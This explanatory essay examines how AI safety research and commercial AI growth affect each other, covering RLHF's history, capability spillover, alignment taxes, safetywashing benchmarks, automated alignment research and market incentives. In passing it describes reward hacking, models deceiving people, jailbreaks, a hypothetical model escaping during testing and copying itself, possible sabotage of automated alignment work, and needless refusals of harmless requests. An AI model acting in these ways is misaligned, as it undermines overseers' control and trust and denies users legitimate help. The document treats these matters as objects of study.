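# How AI safety work and commercial AI growth affect each other

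## What counts as safety work and what counts as speeding up

AI safety work is research, testing, safeguards and oversight whose stated aim is to reduce harm from AI systems. These harms range from a chatbot helping someone carry out a cyberattack to a future system that its developers can no longer control. Much of this work takes place inside the companies that sell AI, and much of the rest depends on those companies for models to study, money or access. Commercial growth therefore affects how much safety work gets done. Safety work also affects commercial growth, because it can make a product easier to sell or keep it off the market. People who disagree about the overall effect often mean different things by "speeding up AI".

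### The actors and what passes between them

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. People in the field call both the systems and their makers "the frontier". Two of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both train models, sell access to them and employ safety researchers. Outside the companies, university groups and non-profits study how models fail and how to prevent it. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, as do government institutes such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Donors pay for much of the non-profit work.

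Some of the donors' money comes from AI companies. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offering price. Coefficient Giving, a funder described in the same article, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health and AI safety. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, reportedly moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was also funding a fellowship for Dan Hendrycks when he and Mantas Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide that discusses how safety research can backfire.

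Staff spread practices from one company to another, sometimes without changing jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who came because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage with some approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

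Findings spread through publication and inspection. Researchers at OpenAI with safety motives developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, and other companies adopted it. Inspection, which is newer, has let the public learn about the pace of commercial development from a safety organisation. Anthropic invited METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, to review internal data and interview staff. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

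### Aims and effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people detect misuse and hidden behaviour. Alignment research makes models less hazardous, for instance less likely to deceive or seek power. Systemic safety research deals with risks in the wider setting, such as malicious use.

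All four categories sort work by its intended purpose, so the labels are weak evidence about results. *Safetywashing* (2024) criticises the assumption that whatever a safety team publishes is relevant to safety. The title refers to presenting a capability improvement as safety progress. A company can do this by reporting a safety score that rises with general ability anyway.

Capability growth is an increase in what the best AI systems can do. Researchers measure it by benchmarks (standard tests), by the length of the tasks that a system can complete, or by economic use. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* defines acceleration as anything that raises the pace of AI development. One of its examples is an alignment research team that happens to find a more efficient training technique. That definition is too loose for judging safety work, because people can easily confuse effects on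 the rate of capability growth with effects on its direction or on how widely people use the systems.

**Rate** is how quickly the best systems reach a given level of ability. Cheaper training and extra investment both raise it. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks in an attempt to lower the rate.

**Direction** concerns what kind of system exists once that level arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases his case for building AI at all on this effect. He writes that whether a criminal can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and that whether developers keep control of it depends on how carefully they train it and how well they can see what it is doing. Two models with the same test scores can differ greatly in both respects, and work that improves either one may not change when that level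 arrives.

**Deployment** concerns how many people and firms use the systems, and for what. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes how OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were adopted by more people. It cautions that the products differed in other ways too. Safety work can also widen deployment by making a system dependable enough to sell, or by persuading the developer that a release is safe even if the work hasn't made the system any safer. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this false sense of security a future danger, because many companies at the time had no safety team that could reassure them.

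These effects influence one another because wider use brings in revenue, which pays for training. But one can occur without the other. For example, a safety test that delays a release by a month limits deployment for that month but doesn't delay the next training run unless the company needed the income.

### Capability spillover and alignment tax

A capability spillover is a gain in general capability that results from work done for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who call this a "capabilities externality", explain it with three models. A researcher starts with model A and tries to raise its score on a safety test. If only that score goes up, the result is model B. If general ability also goes up, the result is model C, and it is unclear whether model C is safer than model A. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page in the AI Safety Book textbook, gives the example of a more capable language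 model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both the safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs, to find out whether a method yields model B or model C. They apply this to anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike what the model has seen before. Detection tends to improve as accuracy improves, but some methods improve detection without much gain in accuracy. Truthfulness is a harder case because it has several parts. Work that makes a model's answers more accurate plainly advances capability, but work on calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) or honesty does so less clearly. The two researchers would direct safety work toward calibration and honesty.

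The two measurements detect a spillover that shows up in the model's scores, but not one that passes through the market, as when a safer model sells better and the proceeds pay for a more capable successor.

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats these as separate costs:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. One way to express it is the extra computing needed to win the ability back: if the safer model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.
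- A development tax is the spending on researchers, human raters and computing. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the post's rough guess is 5–20% of what it cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. The safety training of GPT-3 took about nine months; with code and data to reuse, OpenAI later needed about three.

The tax is negative when safety work improves the product. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, according to the same post. A negative tax removes a company's main reason for skipping the work, which is why many safety researchers want taxes as low as possible. It also means a company would want the work for profit alone, which makes spillover a pressing question.

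### The counterfactual test

How much a piece of work speeds up AI depends on what would have happened without it. If a safety team publishes a training technique that rivals would have found three months later, it speeds up the field by at most three months. The speedup may well be smaller, since progress also depends on chips, data and money.

Some critics think this reasoning is too comfortable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an online post, argues that AI progress compounds, so a small early gain has large consequences later. In the comments, a defender of the post gave a financial example in which a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment that compounds at 20% a year, adding far more than $2 billion (about $12 billion) after ten years. Another commenter replied with the standard equation for exponential growth, dC/dt = kC, where C is the level of capability and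 k is its growth rate. Under this equation, a discovery that multiplies C by m makes every later level of capability arrive (ln m)/k sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late. If capability doubles every four months, a one-off gain of 10% makes later levels arrive about 17 days sooner.

The gap in capability widens with time while the gap in dates stays fixed, so each side is right about a different quantity. The date gap is the one that matters for when a dangerous system arrives, so the commenter has the better argument on that question as long as the discovery doesn't change k. But a discovery could change k by drawing in investors who would otherwise have stayed away, or by setting off a race between companies. The discussion under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is largely about this possibility. A critic there attributed about $10 billion of extra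 AI investment to ChatGPT. The reply put that at 2–5% of a year's total and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, though nobody in the exchange claimed to have measured anything.

It is also hard to know how long rivals would have needed. Amodei puts the usual gap between American AI companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, WPXI reported. This suggests that most head starts are short. But the companies stay close partly because they copy one another, and a firm that can imitate a method in three months might have taken much longer to invent it. The critic of RLHF similarly argued that, apart from Anthropic, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Small contributions also add up. If every safety researcher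 excuses a week of acceleration because a week is little, the field may speed up by much more than a week.

The test applies to benefits as well as costs. If rivals would have found the technique three months later, its inventors can take credit for only three months of extra safety. One participant concluded that RLHF research was therefore neutral overall. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters," where "in a different way" is a claim about direction.

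Counterfactual delay is how much later a capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of safety work. It applies to pauses too. If the leading company stops for six weeks and a rival is one month behind, frontier capabilities arrive at most one month later.

### Differential progress

Even a perfect estimate of the change in dates would not show whether the world is safer. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose looking at relative timing, which society can change by delaying technologies that increase a risk or bringing forward those that reduce it. In AI, differential progress means advancing safety more than the dangerous capabilities it has to keep up with.

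A hypothetical example shows how this can differ from speed alone. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 40, and the world needs 100 units of protection (tests, safeguards, defences) by then. Researchers add 2 units a month, so when the capability arrives, 80 units are in use, 20 fewer than needed.

| What happens | Capability arrives | Protection in use | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
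| No change | Month 40 | 80 | 20 |
| A safety method adds 10 units and speeds capability by 2 months | Month 38 | 86 | 14 |
| Capability speeds up by 2 months, with no gain in safety | Month 38 | 76 | 24 |
| Capability slows by 4 months | Month 44 | 88 | 12 |
| Capability slows by 4 months, but a careless developer gets there first and uses three-quarters of the protection | Month 44 | 66 | 34 |

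The safety method in the second row speeds up capability but still leaves the world safer, because it removes two months of research, worth 4 units, and adds 10. In the last row, the date is later but the world is less safe. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* reports that the writer Scott Alexander feared that pressure from safety advocates would cause this by slowing the most careful companies and letting reckless ones arrive first. The same delay improves safety if the careful companies stay ahead.

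The example depends heavily on the assumption that researchers add 2 units a month whatever happens to capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development harms safety work in two ways. If each generation of models lasts half as long, researchers have half as long to use it for safety work, and competition draws people and computing away from safety. If so, the monthly figure in the example would fall as the deadline moved closer. Someone who expects better models to make safety researchers much more productive would expect the figure to rise, and could accept a larger speed-up.

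### Four answers

Four views of the overall effect recur in the debate. They concern partly different things, so more than one of them can be true.

- Spillovers are small and worth their cost: Christiano holds that safety research accounts for only a small part of total capability progress, and that early work on RLHF had significant value.
- Safety work has fed the race: Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.
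- Safety-minded competitors improve the industry: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes safety something on which its rivals must compete.
- Safety claims serve incumbents: on this view, talk of danger advertises the power of the product and invites rules that favour established firms, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and "regulatory capture".

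## How safety research improves the models it studies

Much of the dispute over spillover concerns RLHF, which began as alignment research and became a standard step in turning a language model into a product. Its history is well documented, partly because its developers have argued in public about whether they should have developed it. The main experiments ran between 2017 and 2022 on models far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of how spillover happens than of how large it is now.

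### The origins of RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. Tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no obvious reward formula, and a system trained on a poor one may satisfy it without doing what its designers wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this problem to concerns about misaligned AI and proposed learning the reward from people's judgments. They also expected a practical benefit, since a solution "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

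In their experiments, people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a game player, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a total score r, and the researchers assumed that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If one clip scores one point more than another, people are expected to choose it about 73% of the time. Training adjusted the scores to fit people's actual choices, while the robot or game player learned to earn high scores. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

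Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of work, from 2011 onward, on learning from human ratings or rankings. They describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep learning; the most similar earlier experiments dealt with much simpler tasks. This history supports the view that someone else would eventually have done the same, though it doesn't show how soon.

Applying RLHF to language took several more years. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls building a language model prototype in mid-2017 that didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a team at OpenAI in 2018 that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

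### What InstructGPT gained

The product that followed was InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
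2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, using 33,000 prompts.
3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. On new prompts, the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

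RLHF made an existing ability much easier to use, without giving the smaller model more knowledge than the larger one. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from answering a request. In an example the researchers chose to illustrate the difference, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Scores on standard tests barely rose, and some fell, so the gain in capability was in how useful the model was to customers.

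The gain also took little computing. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9 and the final reinforcement learning run took 60, which together added less than 2%. Ouyang and colleagues, an alignment team at OpenAI, concluded that the company could do more for its customers by investing in the alignment of existing models than by training larger ones.

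The safety gains were less consistent. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but the two performed similarly without that instruction. InstructGPT was no less biased on two standard tests. When a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's because it had become better at following instructions. Training a model to follow instructions helps its users, but does little to protect the people a malicious user wants to harm.

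### Whether substitutes would have served

Christiano's main defence is that RLHF mattered little to revenue when he wrote, because companies had other ways to make a model useful. He says imitation learning, such as supervised fine-tuning, works nearly as well, and that cruder fixes can deal with many of the obvious faults.

The InstructGPT results allow a rough check. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone in about 73% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 prompted with worked examples in 71%. The formula from the 2017 work converts preference rates like these into score gaps. InstructGPT scores about 1.7 points above plain GPT-3, 1.0 above the supervised model and 0.9 above GPT-3 with examples. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning or worked examples alone would recover between two-fifths and half of InstructGPT's improvement over plain GPT-3.

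The calculation assumes that people's tastes are consistent across comparisons. It probably understates what imitation could have achieved, since a company without RLHF would have collected more than 13,000 prompts. Even so, "nearly as well" looks too strong for the models of 2022. There were substitutes for RLHF, but customers would have noticed the difference.

The larger disagreement is about ChatGPT, which the critic in the same discussion blamed for about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano attributes its success mainly to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try, when few people had noticed how far language models had come. He thinks supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also mentions side-by-side comparisons of OpenAI's last supervised model with its first RLHF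 successor, which showed "real but modest" differences.

Two facts suggest that the decision to release a free chatbot mattered more to the rush of AI investment than the training method did. OpenAI published the InstructGPT results in March 2022, when customers were already using early versions, but the rush came only after ChatGPT's release that November. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained an extremely similar assistant long before then and used it for research with almost no publicity. But a chatbot that often ignored its users might not have spread so quickly, though nobody has tested this.

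The critic also remembered Christiano making a different argument before ChatGPT, but allowed that this memory might be wrong. The argument was that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial use, capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF. That looks weak in hindsight, because companies do overlook profitable ideas, and RLHF may have been one of them for a few years.

Christiano's other defence is that alignment research needed RLHF. Before 2017, he writes, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, and so had little interest in how such training might fail. More ambitious proposals need the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide. Researchers who refused to build anything useful would also miss the engineering experience that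 later safety methods will require.

Christiano adds that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then invested faster once they discovered their mistake. He expects this catching up to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. The argument depends on his belief that most effective safety work will happen close to the arrival of dangerous systems, when researchers can study realistic failures. Someone who thinks early years are just as productive would value the delay more highly. He also says that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

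### Testing the one-percent estimate

In a separate online exchange, Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%. He guessed that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by perhaps only 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power.

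Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. For 10% more researchers to add 3% to that speed, as the estimate requires, the power must be about 0.31. If 10% of a field's researchers work on safety, or one for every nine others, the total speed-up depends on how much each of them adds to capability by accident.

| Average safety researcher's contribution to capability, compared with a capability researcher's | Speed-up of the field |
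|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 0.3% |
| Three-tenths as much | 1% |
| The same | 3.3% |
| Three times as much | 9% |

The estimate holds as long as safety researchers contribute, on average, less than about 30% as much to capability as people trying to advance it. That seems likely for most safety work. With a 1% speed-up, a system otherwise five years away would arrive about 18 days sooner.

An average can mislead, though, if a few ideas account for most of the effect. One participant replied that some of the field's most valuable ideas come from people concerned with safety, and cited Christiano's work on human feedback as a prime example. Christiano answered that the field consistently overrates clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. Where safety-minded people have accelerated AI, he thinks they did so almost entirely by correcting this error sooner than others would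 have, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He doesn't count that acceleration as a side effect of safety research, because those people were trying to advance capabilities.

Christiano is right to separate researchers' motives from the purpose of their work, which some of his critics had confused. One critic claimed that GPT and RLHF both began as alignment strategies. Christiano pointed out that the transformer, the design GPT models use, came from ordinary language research at Google, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to generate text had no connection with alignment.

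His dismissal of clever ideas is harder to accept. He co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which found that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. If one idea in several years can do that, we can't measure the total effect by counting researchers. His estimate is reasonable for typical safety work but could be far too low for the rare project that removes an obstacle to selling AI.

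Christiano has also estimated his own contribution, in what he calls wild guesses. He thinks his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10, sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He has also written, about riskier kinds of safety experiments, that people can be expected to underestimate the dangers of their own work, and the same caution applies to his guesses.

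Even a larger figure wouldn't settle whether the work was worth doing. Christiano suggests scoring a project as its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes. X is the rate at which one would trade the two, and most people in the debate have not said what theirs is. Under this rule, a project with ten units of safety and one of acceleration scores higher than a project with one unit of safety and no acceleration if X is below nine.

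### Reward hacking and interpretability

Reward hacking happens when a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Research on preventing it tends to improve models directly, because a reward that a system can hack also trains it poorly for the intended task. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting human comparisons throughout training stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model and improved its performance.

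InstructGPT had a milder version of the problem. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, and the researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging for its own sake. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer and then offered several theories. Fixing this would make the model more honest and more pleasant to use.

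A related field, scalable oversight, studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. *Safetywashing* describes how researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean giving a model feedback on its reasoning and improving its mathematics. Those are also central aims of capability research. Safety and capability researchers who work on rewards and oversight therefore often use the same tools, but they choose to study different failures.

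Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside models, has a weaker record of improving them. In the exchange that produced the one-percent estimate, another participant said he could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it. Christiano thought its effect on capability was often far from zero, especially for work that does explain what a model is doing. A third participant expected interpretability to inspire better model designs and cited one new design as an early example. None of them offered a measurement, and the exchange predates much of the recent work in the field. They may have disagreed mainly about how well interpretability succeeds, since understanding how a model works would make it easier to improve.

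### Separating safety scores from capability scores

Claims about spillover would be easier to settle if researchers could measure safety separately from general ability. *Safetywashing* tests whether existing benchmarks do this. The researchers first built a capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They arranged the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of columns on which the models differ most. If B is the table and w holds the weights, the score of model i is

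capability score of i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. In a sample of models, the strongest, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and the weakest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, scored −7.56.

In the second step, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

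| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting harmful requests that another model has disguised | −0.43 |
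| MACHIAVELLI | Behaviour in text games that tempt players to seek power | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make a weapon | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the first four rows look like further measures of capability. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability and training compute this closely. A company can raise its score on any of these by training a bigger model. Bigger models do worse on the benchmarks with negative figures, and research on those problems is less likely to duplicate what companies are doing anyway.

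A test's research area did not reliably predict its correlation. ANLI, an older test that uses trick questions, and TAP both belong to adversarial robustness, yet ANLI's correlation is 0.82. The correlation also depends on the metric. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlates at about 0.96 with accuracy. It is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. When the researchers measured the calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.20.

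A high correlation shows only that more capable models tend to score higher on the safety test, which is a narrower claim than the word "safetywashing" suggests. Comparing finished models can't show whether safety research improves capability. For example, a researcher might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable. Detecting such spillover requires comparing the same model before and after applying the safety method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, but the correlation suggests that ordinary progress will probably improve it, so extra safety research may add little. *Safetywashing* also warns that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

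Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found further limits in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which tested agents, meaning models that act through software tools. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, a model decides whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The usual score, which gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour, had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test. The correlation was only 0.16 when they counted just how often models correctly recognised safe behaviour. The same answers could therefore pass or fail as a measure of safety, depending on the scoring method. The usual score was also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

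Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Recognising safe behaviour had a correlation of 0.85 with the knowledge test in the first nine models, but 0.16 in the full set of 20. Two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 in seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared in a sample of 18. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which makes its results more reliable, but its exact figures could still change with a different selection.

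*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models similarly, which supports using a single capability score. Safety tests meant to measure the same property often ranked the models differently. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the rankings matched capability tests more closely than they matched other tests of the same property.

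BBQ, a test of social bias, may also measure reasoning. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ followed scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Buyers may therefore mistake a measure of reasoning for a measure of bias.

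The study also found that benchmark scores often correlated because the tests had a similar format, such as using another AI model to grade the answers. In some analyses, format predicted these correlations better than subject did. Some of the overlap between safety and capability scores may therefore come from how researchers write and mark tests.

GPQA, a benchmark built for safety research, has given every developer a target for general progress. Its graduate-level science questions were intended for experiments in scalable oversight, and *Safetywashing* included it among the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.78 with general capabilities. Wang and colleagues use it as one of their two measures of capability.

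### What safety training costs now

Any capability lost through safety training would offset some of the spillover. RLHF did cause such losses at first. After the reinforcement learning step, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues worried that this "alignment tax" would encourage people to use models that were "unaligned but more capable". They reduced it by mixing some of the type of training originally used for GPT-3 into the reinforcement learning step. The new version overtook GPT-3 on the everyday reasoning test but remained behind on translation and two reading tests, and the contractors liked its answers as much as the earlier version's.

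Chat training can also make models less safe. *Safetywashing* found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in the base models they were built from. Training models to please people seems to have made their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the main drawback of making models safer is now that they become less useful. Desai and colleagues found a strong trade-off across models between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Each needless refusal is a small failure of the product, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for better safety research.

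Wang and colleagues tested whether safer models are worse at completing tasks. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found no significant relationship between three safety scores and success at 40 simulated retail tasks. The sample of about 20 models was too small to reveal any but a very strong relationship, so the study could have missed a moderate harm or benefit. Neither study followed a single model through its safety training, as the InstructGPT team did, and companies' models differ for many reasons besides safety training.

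### Automated alignment researchers

Experiments in which AI systems do the safety research themselves provide a more direct measurement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general capability.

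The best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, to longer test conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one in the experiment. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also designed methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. However, the researchers had only one attempt, which makes the agents' advantage less impressive. More surprisingly, giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't help them.

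If general ability stays about the same, these methods come closer to differential progress than RLHF did. But an agent that can propose training data and improve a score for honesty could presumably do the same for a score in mathematics or programming. Nothing in the basic procedure is specific to safety, though the experiment didn't test other uses. A developer that built such agents for alignment would have most of what it needed to automate capability research, where success is often easier to score.

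*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why the two kinds of research might not benefit equally. Much alignment work consists of what the paper calls fuzzy tasks, whose results are hard for anyone to check, such as predicting whether a model will behave well in an untested situation. The paper considers a chain in which each generation of AI systems helps to align the next. Even if the systems don't sabotage the work, they could make systematic errors that neither they nor human researchers notice. The developers would then fail to align the next system while believing that they had succeeded.

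The Anthropic Fellows chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, so their results show that automation works where a good test exists but don't answer this objection. The studies by Desai and Wang suggest that good safety tests are still scarce, whereas developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically. Unless safety measurement improves, the same agents could speed up capability research more than the alignment research their makers built them to do.

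## When customers and markets pay for safety

A company has a commercial reason to do safety work when its customers will pay for the result. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer its clients will pay more for a model that answers correctly and doesn't leak private data. It has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Growing sales therefore fund safety work, but mostly on problems that affect the buyers themselves.

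### What buyers notice

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates product accidents, which harm a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which harm other people. A coding agent that puts a bug into a customer's main computer systems causes a product accident. A model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits cybercrimes causes a non-product accident.

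Competition gives companies a reason to prevent frequent product accidents, such as hallucinations, where a model presents invented claims as fact. Trout argues that unreliability slows the adoption of AI in core financial work, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

Some safeguards protect both buyers and other people. A model that resists jailbreaks spares the buyer an embarrassing incident and may protect a stranger from an attack. Suppose such a safeguard costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to buyers and $9 million to everyone else. Its total benefit is $10 million, but a company that can charge only its buyers would lose $2 million on it.

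Buyers also can't pay for safety they can't see. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Business customers of AI companies have a similar problem, because the systems are complex, change quickly and learn from data that outsiders can't inspect.

Markets are least likely to reward companies for preventing rare catastrophes, since doing so gives them no dependable advantage over their rivals. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests as evidence of neglect, along with OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question listed biased AI among its examples of safety research, about as many wanted more priority but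 fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part, but a change of wording is weak evidence for that. The other evidence is anecdotal, and all of it predates Anthropic's 2026 decision to delay a training run.

### Whether businesses want controllable models

Amodei holds that safety attracts customers. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and what companies want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". According to Semafor's summary of his view in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), businesses want models they can easily control and understand. He also argues that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to earn money from advertising and so have a reason to make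 their products addictive.

A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's model, Claude, more secure. But Kahn reports that Claude wins business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals". The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office tasks because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

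Surveys of buyers mostly find that performance drives their choices. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reached this conclusion after surveying 150 technical decision-makers in the summer of 2025. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had changed nothing and only 11% had switched suppliers, so no more than 11% could have moved to a safer rival.

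By contrast, in Menlo Ventures' survey a year earlier, organisations that moved to a new model cited security and safety (46%) slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). The gaps are too small to establish a ranking, and "security and safety" could mean anything from encrypted data to resistance to jailbreaks. In the same passage, Menlo Ventures attributes part of Anthropic's growth to businesses switching when its new model became the best available.

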